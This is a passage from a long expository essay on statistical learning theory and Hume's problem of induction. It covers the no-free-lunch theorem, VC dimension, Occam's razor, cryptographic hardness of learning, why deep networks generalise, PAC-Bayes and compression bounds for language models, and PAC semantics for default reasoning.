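The guarantee also depends on choosing a class of rules in advance, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows why some choice is unavoidable. In the textbook version, a learner sorts inputs into yes and no after seeing fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has, with probability at least 1/7, an error of at least 1/8.

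Most of the proof comes from the earlier argument about shattered sets. If a learner sees at most half of a set of equally likely inputs, the learner's average error is at least 1/4 for some labelling of the set.

To get from this average to a probability, let p be the chance that the learner's error is at least 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. The conclusion in lecture notes from the University of British Columbia is that every algorithm fails on at least one distribution. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has since turned the textbook proof into one that a computer can check.

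The no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with the guarantee for the mushroom program, which gets 500 examples when there are more than a million kinds of mushroom. The theorem implies that some target gives the program an error of at least 12.5% with a probability of at least 14%. The PAC guarantee implies that if the target is a conjunction, the program's error exceeds 5% with a probability of at most 5%. A target that gives the program such a large error so often therefore cannot be a conjunction.

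Such targets are easy to find. Suppose a mushroom is edible exactly when it has an even number of the 20 properties, and all combinations of the properties are equally common. After the program has seen about two dozen edible specimens, it will almost certainly have crossed out every condition on its list. It then accepts every mushroom and misclassifies half of them.

A different program could learn this rule from about 350 examples by choosing among the roughly two million rules of the form "edible when an even (or odd) number of the properties on a certain list are present". But if the true rule were "grows on wood and does not bruise", every rule it could choose would be wrong about at least a quarter of the mushrooms. Which rules a program can learn therefore depends on the class its designer chose.

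### Justification relative to a model

David Wolpert, who published early no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, drew a more sceptical conclusion, that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2021) illustrates his reasoning with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 ways of predicting each morning from the ones before. Each of the 128 makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

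The methods perform equally well only if all eight histories get the same weight. Carnap rejected this weighting because it rules out learning from experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert needed to defend it and never did. This leaves the weaker claim that no algorithm does well in every situation in which some algorithm would.

They argue that even the weaker claim doesn't threaten most standard methods, because it concerns algorithms whose only input is data. Picking the rule with the fewest mistakes also requires a class of rules to pick from, which they call a model. We can reasonably expect such a method to do well relative to whatever class we give it.

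This is enough to tell good methods from bad ones. With a finite class of |H| rules and n examples, the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample has an expected error within √(ln|H|/2n) of the lowest in the class. For conjunctions of 20 properties and 20,500 examples, that is about 2.3 percentage points. By the same mathematics, the perverse method of picking the rule with the most mistakes has an expected error within 2.3 points of the highest in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to regard these two methods as equally justified, and they seem right. The perverse method is a form of counterinduction, so we have a proof that induction is better, provided that the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

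Hume's question now seems to apply to the choice of class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald partly accept this. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a mistake like inferring from "everyone has a mother" that someone is everyone's mother. Every induction needs some assumption, but inductions need not all share one, such as the uniformity of nature. A forester who considers only rules about wood, rings, bruising and smell relies on beliefs about mushrooms, not about nature as a whole. But the forester got those beliefs from earlier inductions, which had assumptions of their own. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the regress soon leads out of machine learning and back to the original problem.

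However, a bad choice of class can usually be detected. In a 2025 sequel, also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg points out that when the VC dimension is small enough for the sample size, a rule's error on the sample is probably close to its true error. If the forest follows the even-number rule, every conjunction will misclassify about half of a large sample, and the forester will know to try another class. There is no similar check on whether next year's mushrooms will come from this year's distribution. The forester can test that only by waiting until next year, when the same question will arise about the following year. Hume's problem therefore remains mostly in the assumption of a shared distribution rather than in the choice of class.

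### Telling whether the theorem applies

Harman and Kulkarni's condition, that the class of rules has finite VC dimension, is useful only to people who can tell whether it holds. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, proved that there is no general procedure for determining this from the formula of arithmetic that defines the class.

Zhao showed how to turn any computer program into a formula whose class has finite VC dimension exactly when the program halts on only finitely many inputs. No algorithm can decide whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs, so no algorithm can decide whether the class defined by a formula has finite VC dimension. Both problems are harder than deciding whether a program halts on a given input. Even an algorithm that could change its answer any finite number of times before settling on one couldn't solve them.

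For Zhao, the problem of induction returns one level up, because we now need to know when the condition for induction's reliability holds. Yet Zhao concedes that we can usually tell once we fix a particular class, which weakens the objection a good deal. Scientists choose their own classes, rather than being given arbitrary formulas of arithmetic, and can choose ones they understand. Similarly, programmers write programs that they know will halt, although no method determines this for all programs.

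Zhao's draft mistakenly gives polynomials of arbitrarily high degree as an example of a class with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is finite for any fixed degree, but as Sterkenburg notes, it is infinite for the class of all polynomials. Given any finite set of points, a polynomial of high enough degree can pass above or below each one in any pattern we choose.

### Can simplicity choose the class?

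We would have less to assume if we could use mathematics to choose the class. The obvious candidate for guiding that choice is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. In 1987 Blumer and colleagues published a theorem that many textbooks present as support for it. The theorem concerns "Occam algorithms", which find a rule that fits all the examples and takes much less space to write down than the examples do. Any such algorithm is a PAC learner, because there aren't many short rules. At most 2³² rules can be written in exactly 32 bits, so it is very unlikely that a bad one among them would fit 500 examples.

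Daniel Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, objected that the proof depends on how many rules there are and not on how simple they are. We can see this with the mushrooms. Instead of the 3.5 billion conjunctions, pick 3.5 billion rules by lottery from all the possible rules about 20 properties. Almost every one of them would take about a million bits to write down. If one of these monsters fits 500 specimens, the formula gives it exactly the same guarantee as a conjunction. In a note called *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Cosma Shalizi makes the same point using very long programs with prime serial numbers. (The catch with a lottery is that none of the chosen rules is likely to fit.)

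Herrmann went further, claiming that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex rules learns just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that this algorithm is not well defined, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long and there may be no most complex rules to start from. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until it reaches the target. They see this search order as a practical advantage, but agree with Herrmann that it gives no reason to think simpler rules are more likely to be true.

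Sterkenburg defends a more modest version of Occam's razor, which applies to classes of rules rather than to individual rules. Whether a rule is simple depends on the language used to describe it, as with "green" and "grue", but renaming the rules in a class doesn't change its VC dimension. A learner who wants a guarantee needs a class of finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. So learners have a reason to express what they already believe as a class of small VC dimension, as far as they honestly can. Without that condition, they could choose a class with only one rule. It has VC dimension zero and a perfect guarantee, since the learner is certain to find the best rule in it, but the learner would learn nothing from the data.

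VC dimension doesn't always match what scientists mean by simplicity, either. Strevens gave the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which many people regard as a model of simplicity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers could keep the theory by supposing that there was an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation when Mercury strayed, but the planet they supposed, Vulcan, does not exist. A theory that can accommodate such different observations may well have a high VC dimension. Harman and Kulkarni replied that they think of VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity.

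The theory gives a learner good reason to commit to only a few possibilities, but the learner still has to choose which possibilities those are, because the theory doesn't identify the right class.

### Rivals and ravens

These guarantees depend mostly on the shared distribution, but Schurz's meta-induction doesn't assume one. It averages the predictions of a pool of methods, giving each a weight. By a standard result, with m methods and n predictions, suitable weights keep its average error within √(ln m/(2n)) of the best method's. With ten methods and 1,000 predictions, the gap is at most 3.4 percentage points, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

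An ordinary way to choose between learning algorithms is to train each on half the data and keep the one that does best on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound for this method similar to Schurz's, √(ln m/n), or 4.8 points for ten algorithms and 1,000 examples. It also measures success against the available rivals, but it requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution. That assumption lets it cover the chosen algorithm's error on new cases, whereas Schurz's bound covers only the predictions that the averaging method has already made.

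Schurz uses the result in two steps. First, meta-induction is justified by a proof that nobody who uses it will do much worse in the long run than the best method they know of. Second, ordinary induction has done better than its rivals so far, so meta-induction favours it. Schurz argues that this appeal to the track record is not circular, because the proof that justifies it does not assume that induction works.

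The reasoning is sound, but it justifies less than it seems to. Suppose the pool contains one forecaster who predicts that emeralds are green and another who predicts that they are grue, with equal starting weights. Both have perfect records up to time *t*, so for the first emerald after *t* the average is split evenly between green and blue. Meta-induction will soon predict about as well as whichever forecaster turns out to be right, but it gives no reason to favor either color for that first emerald.

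Daniel Steel's answer to Hume comes from formal learning theory, which studies whether a method is sure to settle on the truth eventually, whatever the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains the approach with the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist says yes after the first black raven and changes to no if a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptical one never goes beyond the evidence. Both end up with the right answer if a non-black raven eventually appears, but if all ravens are black, only the bold one ever gives the right answer.

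Steel argued that in simple problems of this kind, following a principle of induction is necessary and sufficient for being sure to reach the truth. His means-ends argument is that anyone who wants to reach the truth has to generalise at some point. Because he supports it with a proof, the argument avoids the circularity Hume identified. It doesn't require nature to be uniform, and Steel even accepts the sceptic's point that the next raven could be white.

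But an ornithologist who waits until she has seen a million black ravens before generalising is also sure to reach the truth eventually. Like Reichenbach's, the criterion sets no limit on how many observations this may take, so we can't use it to decide what to expect of the next raven. PAC learning does limit the number of examples needed, but it has to assume that past and future examples come from the same distribution.

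### An answer or a change of subject

The best case that the narrowing succeeded is inference from a random sample to an existing population. Suppose a merchant has a million dried mushrooms in a warehouse and draws 20,500 of them by lot, returning each one before the next draw. The merchant finds the conjunction that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. With 95% confidence, its error rate on the whole warehouse will be within five percentage points of the best conjunction's. The merchant has inferred something about mushrooms that nobody has examined, without assuming that nature is uniform or that any conjunction is correct, because the lottery takes the place of both assumptions. The merchant does have to trust that the lottery is fair and that the mushrooms won't change in storage, but these are small, specific claims that people know how to investigate. Much of science consists of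 such inferences, and nothing in Hume's argument indicates that their reliability can be quantified.

The best argument that Harman and Kulkarni's proposal changed the subject is that nobody can sample at random from next year's mushrooms. Every sample comes from the past, and Hume asked whether the future will resemble the past. A sceptic can accept that these theorems follow from their premises without granting the premises, and so still see no reason to expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing. This seems to settle that Harman and Kulkarni did not answer Hume. The merchant can still rely on the guarantee when selling the mushrooms in the warehouse, but Leibniz's point about new diseases applies to next year's crop.

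## Secret-key functions and neural networks: where the guarantee stops helping

When a fair lottery picks the mushrooms, the merchant can count on new ones being like the sampled ones. Learning can still fail, because finding a rule that fits the examples may take far too long. Large neural networks, by contrast, learn quickly and predict well, although the classical bounds give no reason to expect this.

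### A rule that nobody can find

Suppose a machine answers yes or no to any input, using a public procedure and a secret 128-bit key. Each key gives one rule, so the class contains 2¹²⁸ rules. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula for finite classes requires 20 × (88.72 + 3.00), or about 1,835 examples. Anyone who finds a key that agrees with all of them can be 95% confident that it will give the right answer on at least 95% of new inputs.

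If the cipher is good, 1,835 examples are more than enough to determine the key. A wrong key agrees with the true one on about half of all inputs, so its chance of agreeing on 150 random inputs is about 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The chance that any wrong key does so is less than one in four million, so even 150 examples are almost certainly enough. But a computer that tried a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

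A cleverer learner can't avoid this search if the cipher is sound. A sound cipher's outputs look random, meaning that no efficient program without the key can tell them from coin tosses. Suppose some efficient learner could predict them. We could then train it on some of the machine's answers and check its predictions on others. It would be right half the time on coin tosses and more often on the cipher, so it would be exactly the kind of program that a sound cipher rules out. In 1986 Oded Goldreich and colleagues showed how to build such functions from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. (Strictly, these theorems concern how the work grows as keys get longer. 128 bits is just a length at which the search is already hopeless.)

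In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) looked for much simpler rules that are just as hard to learn. They started from public-key cryptography, in which Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her and keeps the method for decrypting them secret. In the RSA system, she multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, with an exponent, such as 3. To send the number 4, Bob cubes it and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Because Alice knows the primes, she can work out the exponent for decryption, 7. She raises 31 to the seventh power, takes the remainder again and gets 4. An eavesdropper, Eve, knows only 33 and 3. She could easily factor 33, but cryptographers assume that no ordinary computer can efficiently factor numbers hundreds of digits long.

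Kearns and Valiant treated Eve as a learner trying to predict whether an encrypted number came from an odd number. She can make labelled examples by encrypting numbers herself. For example, 31 comes from an even number (4), and 26 comes from an odd one (5). By an earlier theorem, anyone who could predict this even slightly better than chance could recover whole messages. So if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can do so, even though Eve can make as many examples as she has time for.

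The rule is simple to compute for anyone who knows the secret, and Kearns and Valiant made it simpler by adding to each example the results of repeatedly squaring the encrypted number. For 31 these are 31, 4 and 16, and their product leaves a remainder of 4, which is Bob's message. Eve gains nothing from this, since she could do the squaring herself. Fairly short logical formulas can then compute the rule, as can finite automata, which read an input one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and shallow circuits of threshold units, a simplified kind of neural network. If RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm learns any of these classes.

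Letting Eve express her answer in another form doesn't help her, because any program that predicted well would break the cipher. It does help with some other classes. For example, Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that, on standard assumptions, rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" are intractable to learn if the learner must answer with a rule of the same form. But every such rule is equivalent to "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)", and Valiant's crossing-out method learns rules of that form quickly. Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov also proved in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, on the same cryptographic assumptions as before, logical formulas remain hard to learn even if the learner may ask about inputs of its own choosing.

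"Learnable" therefore has two meanings. A class is learnable from enough data if its VC dimension is finite, which is true of formulas of any fixed length. It is learnable in feasible time only if an efficient algorithm can find a good rule, and probably no such algorithm exists for these formulas. Eve has enough evidence and a guarantee that any key fitting it will work, but she can't find one. Researchers trying to explain neural networks may face the same problem.

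### Networks that memorise

Kearns and Valiant's result for threshold circuits rules out only an efficient learner that succeeds for every such circuit and every distribution, including those that come from ciphers. This is consistent with neural networks learning to sort photographs of cats and lorries well, as they do, since those photographs don't come from ciphers.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them little by little in whichever direction reduces the errors on the examples, a method called gradient descent. The hypothesis class is the set of all rules the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

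Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much this class can fit. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories such as airplanes, cats and ships. They trained several standard networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one. Training still succeeded with the same settings, and took only a small constant factor longer. They had expected it to fail or slow down a lot, because random labels contain nothing to learn.

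| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

All three networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They also memorised nearly all the random labels, but did no better on new photographs than guessing, which gives 10%. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, memorised 95.2% of about a million random labels.

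This makes the standard bounds useless here. The guarantee for agnostic learning relied on *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, every rule in the class has nearly the same error on the sample as on new data. A bound of this kind depends only on the class, the number of examples and the confidence required, so it is the same for true labels as for random ones. With random labels, the small Inception network had an error of 0% on the sample and about 90% on new photographs, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. For the true labels, the same bound implies only that the error is at most about 90%, which guessing also achieves. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is true but too weak to be informative.

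The VC dimension leads to the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can label n inputs of d numbers each in every possible way. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a network with about 103,000 weights can shatter the training set of 50,000 photographs. For a class with a VC dimension of 50,000, Blumer and colleagues' formula requires about 64 million examples for an error of 5%.

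The same training procedure also reached rules that fit random labels, so the rules within its reach don't form a simple class either, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Counting only those rules in the bound, instead of the whole class, therefore doesn't help. The networks also classify well without regularisation, which means measures that discourage complicated rules. The small Inception network classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly without two such measures and 89.05% with them.

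### Why a smaller class may not help

A theorist could still restrict the class to the rules that training produces on real data, excluding those it produces on random labels. Many of the bounds that followed Zhang and colleagues' experiment were attempts at something like this, usually based on the size of the trained weights or their distance from their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that some of these bounds get worse with more data. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits. At the rates they measured, using 16 times as many examples would cut the test error to about a third but make two prominent bounds more than six times larger. These bounds increase with the size of the weights, which grew with the number of examples. The bounds behaved better when training processed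 more examples at a time, so the effect depends on the training settings.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no restriction of the class is enough. In their example, each input has a few coordinates that carry the signal and very many that are pure noise. The learner sums the training inputs, subtracting those labelled "no", and scores a new input by how well it matches this sum. The signal contributes 4 points towards the right answer. The noise in a new input has almost nothing in common with the noise in the sum, so the total stays near 4 and the answer is right. When the learner scores a training input, that input's own noise is already part of the sum, so the match adds about 32 more points.

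Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input. The signal still contributes 4 points, but the noise contributes about −32, so the learned rule misclassifies every altered input. Because the noise is symmetric, the altered set is exactly as probable a sample as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for all the learned rules at once on nearly all samples. It may exclude a small share of samples, but these must be the same for every rule, so it can't exclude every rule's own altered set. It must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points, even if the class contains only rules that make almost no errors on new data.

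Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in a network trained in the ordinary way. The two categories were points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network made errors on new points less often as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn rules that are simple on a large scale, with tiny irregularities around the training examples. These irregularities rarely affect a new input, but they prevent uniform convergence.

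The "may" in their title is appropriate because they designed these examples to make uniform convergence fail, and they don't rule out that it works for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The result also doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for a class to be learnable and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

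### A separate price for each rule

A more successful approach gives each rule its own bound. Before seeing the data, the theorist assigns each rule h a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to no more than 1. In the form given by Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

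Here R(h) is the rule's true error, R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, and Δ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 when we count mistakes. The last term is a penalty that is smaller for rules with more weight.

The proof is almost the same as for finite classes, where each rule had an equal share, δ/|H|, of the allowed chance of failure. Here rule h has the share δP(h), and Hoeffding's inequality gives the corresponding penalty. The weights resemble those that Carnap gave to possible states of the world, but the guarantee holds even if they are badly chosen, although the bound is then loose.

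This is the simplest of the PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. In the general version, the learner may return a probability distribution over rules, and the penalty depends on how much that distribution differs from the weights chosen in advance.

One way to choose each rule's weight is by file size. If a rule takes C bits to write down, in a code where no file is the beginning of another, its weight can be 2⁻ᶜ, and ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69C. The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters, which take about 53 million bits to store at 32 bits each. With 50,000 photographs, the penalty is about 1,900 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would require compressing the trained network to about 180 bytes.

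A compression bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which a bound based on the class alone could not do. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels contains all the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits, and no method can compress it much below that. The penalty is therefore at least about 107 points, which makes the bound rightly vacuous.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained one of the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks, using handwritten digits. Their bound became vacuous when they trained on noisy labels. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed, with 95% confidence, that a compressed network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. These results tend to hold for a compressed or randomised network rather than the one produced by ordinary training, as Nagarajan and Kolter noted of the earlier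 bounds.

### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. A bound on the average loss is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing all tokens with equal probability, which is not a high standard. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Guessing gives 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss was 7.37. With 32,000 data points for calibration instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous. The bound for the larger Gemma-2B was better, at 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing.

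Most of the best bounds rely on compression. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computing. They compressed the models by rounding each weight to about four bits. As the models grew, rounding did less damage and the loss varied less, so the bound on the gap between training loss and true loss shrank.

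In *Requential Coding* (July 2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues reduced the description to about one bit per weight by describing how to train the network rather than its final weights. One network, the teacher, trains on real text. A second network, the student, generates many candidate batches of text, and the method picks one so that the pick follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and the list of picks can repeat the student's training. The list is short because each pick takes few bits when the two networks' predictions are already close.

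With 20 tokens per weight and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, going from four bits per weight to one lowers one of the bound's two penalty terms from about 1.5 to under 0.4 and roughly halves the other. Guessing has a loss of about 10.8 in the same units. Qiu and colleagues' bound is better than the four-bit bound would be even if rounding did no damage, and it improves as models grow. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, as expected if the model was starting to memorise.

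These bounds apply to the student, not the teacher, although the two perform similarly. Writing the descriptions down would be impractical, because finding the right picks takes time that grows exponentially with the disagreement between the networks. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate how long they would be, which is enough for the bound.

Bounds are tighter for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models that learn from problems whose answers a program can check, in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. Because the original model exists before fine-tuning, they needed to describe only the change to it. They fine-tuned a model in the usual way, then trained a second copy of the original to imitate the fine-tuned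 model while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers. On average, this made the change 14,796 times more compressible, and the models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of what the compressed models achieved and 9–51% above that of the original model. The guarantee assumes that the original model was not already trained on the sampled problems.

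### Guaranteeing success and explaining it

Wilson thinks that understanding deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. He shows that a polynomial of degree 150 can behave much as the networks did, if the learner penalises higher powers more heavily. It fits simple data with a simple curve, and it can also fit pure noise perfectly. He advises preferring simple rules within a large class instead of making the class small. Large networks seem to have this preference built in, and the short descriptions that Qiu and colleagues found for them support his view.

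It is less clear where the preference comes from. Wilson argues that gradient descent is not essential, citing experiments in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they fit the data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes experiments by Peleg and Hein in which this guess-and-check method did worse than gradient descent, and making networks wider helped only gradient descent.

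Sterkenburg and colleagues reject Wilson's conclusion. They accept the classical theorems and agree that anyone who wants their guarantees must meet their conditions. But those theorems connect good predictions to the simplicity of a class, whereas Wilson appeals to the simplicity of individual rules, which depends on the language used to describe them. A compression bound is tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in a code chosen beforehand. No theorem implies that this will be true for photographs or text. Lotfi and colleagues attribute it to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is a plausible assumption about the world.

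I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions.

If a compressed network still fits the data, the bound requires no assumption that the world is simple, because the size of the file is known. Wilson is right that the classical theory can guarantee such a network's accuracy. But testing the network on 10,000 photographs that played no part in its training gives a guarantee much more easily. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error is then, with 95% confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error, however many weights it has. The main reason to want a compression bound is therefore to explain why networks succeed, and here Sterkenburg and colleagues have the better argument. The bound shows that a network which fits the data and compresses well will predict well, but it doesn't explain why training on real photographs produces such a network.

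PAC learning's definition of success clearly gives the right result here. Judged by how rarely it errs on new data from the same source, the small Inception network succeeded with the true labels and failed with the random ones. The theorems about classes can't explain the difference, because they apply equally to both cases. They show that a guarantee covering every distribution requires a small enough class, but a learner can succeed on one distribution without such a guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that VC theory is not wrong but that worst-case counting is often too coarse for deep learning.

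A fuller explanation would have to draw on what photographs and text are like. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of the simplicity may come from the people who collect and sort the data, and that the right assumptions may differ from one field to another. A guarantee that holds for every distribution can't provide such an explanation, because it uses nothing specific to any one distribution.

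## Commonsense rules judged by how often they hold

PAC learning judges one prediction at a time, but people also draw conclusions by combining several pieces of knowledge. Someone who knows that birds fly and that flying animals can cross a fence can conclude that a fence won't contain a new bird. Most everyday rules like these have exceptions. Penguins, ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings don't fly. In ordinary logic, a single penguin makes "all birds fly" false, and anyone who accepts both the rule and the fact that penguins are flightless birds has a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

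Logicians spent much of the 1980s designing systems that tolerate exceptions. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. *Notes on Default Reasoning* (Shapiro 2004) gives an example where a new premise should do so. If birds fly, and Chilly is a penguin and therefore a bird, we expect Chilly to fly until we learn that penguins don't. Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe three nonmonotonic approaches. Circumscription considers the interpretations of the facts that contain the fewest abnormalities, default logic adds rules of inference that apply unless something blocks them, and autoepistemic logic models a reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs. Even a single system could support incompatible conclusions. Suppose one rule is "unless there is reason to think Ann is at home, Ben is", and another is the same with the names exchanged. We can conclude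 that Ben is at home or that Ann is, and the rules don't favour either. Logicians judged these systems largely by whether they gave intuitive answers in examples like Chilly's, and intuitions differed. *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore 1985) argues that the earlier nonmonotonic logics didn't quite capture the intuitions behind them, and proposes autoepistemic logic instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* still lists half a dozen families of such logics.

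### Valid most of the time

Valiant proposed a different standard in *Robust logics* (2000), now known as PAC semantics. Its definition of validity refers to a probability distribution D over the cases a reasoner will meet:

> A rule is (1 − ε)-valid if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε in a case drawn from D.

A PAC learner's rule already meets this standard, so a system can reason with the rule as soon as it has learned it. Valiant wanted systems to get their knowledge from the world in this way, without needing a programmer who knew everything and never contradicted themselves.

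Under this standard, whether a rule is correct depends partly on where it is applied. "Birds fly" is 0.99-valid in most woods and false of nearly every bird in a penguin colony, and the standard doesn't define its validity apart from a setting. This settles many disputes about defaults, but it leaves out part of what people mean by them. "Stop at a red light" is a convention, and drivers who ignore it don't make it less correct. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although drakes and ducklings don't lay any. Neither rule does well if we count cases, so PAC semantics covers only defaults that are claims about frequency.

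In return, we can calculate how far to trust a chain of reasoning. Suppose each of these rules holds for 99% of the animals a forester meets:

1. If it is a bird, it flies.
2. If it flies, it nests off the ground.
3. If it nests off the ground, its eggs are safe from foxes.

Together, the three rules imply that if an animal is a bird, its eggs are safe from foxes. This conclusion follows logically for any animal that obeys all three rules, so it can fail only for an animal that breaks at least one. At most 1% of animals break each rule, so at most 1% + 1% + 1% = 3% break any of them, and the conclusion holds for at least 97% of animals.

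Valiant proved a result of this kind for chaining, the step-by-step use of if-then rules. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, pointed out that the argument works for every logically sound derivation. If the premises are (1 − ε₁)-valid, (1 − ε₂)-valid and so on, the conclusion is at least (1 − ε₁ − ε₂ − …)-valid. This bound holds whether the premises fail together or separately.

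Nobody can improve on this sum without knowing more about D. Suppose 1% of the animals are birds that don't fly, 1% are birds that fly but nest on the ground, and 1% are birds that fly and nest in trees where foxes can reach the eggs. Each of these birds breaks exactly one rule and has unsafe eggs. If all the other animals obey the rules, the conclusion holds for exactly 97% of the animals.

The guarantee therefore weakens as the chain gets longer. With 100 rules at ε = 0.01, the sum reaches 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. To get back to 97%, each rule would need an ε of 0.0003, which takes about 33 times as many examples per rule by the formula for finite classes. The chance of an unlucky sample also adds up. If the forester learned each of the three rules with δ = 0.01, there is up to a 3% chance that at least one of them has an error above ε. Still, the number of examples needed per rule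 and the bound on the chance of an unlucky sample grow only in proportion to the length of the chain. Valiant (2008) had this in mind in *Knowledge Infusion* when he wrote of errors bounded by the inverse of the effort put into learning.

### Answering questions without writing down the rules

Writing down common sense is slow. Juba and Li (2015), in *Lecture 18*, estimate that it consists of ten million to a hundred million pieces of knowledge. Cyc, a project that began recording such knowledge by hand in the 1980s, had about seven million assertions by the time of the lecture and was far from complete. Learning the rules from examples avoids recording them by hand, but it can be intractable even with plenty of data, as with the secret-key functions.

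Roni Khardon and Dan Roth avoided this problem in *Learning to Reason* (1997). They judged a system by its answers, without requiring it to produce a description of the world first. In one of their results, the possible situations are those that fit an unknown formula of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D) or …", and the system must say whether a given statement holds in all of them. No known method could efficiently learn the formula from random examples, and *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) notes later evidence that none exists. Answering the questions from a written description can be NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for that either. Yet Khardon and Roth proved that a system that learns in order to answer these questions can both learn and answer efficiently.

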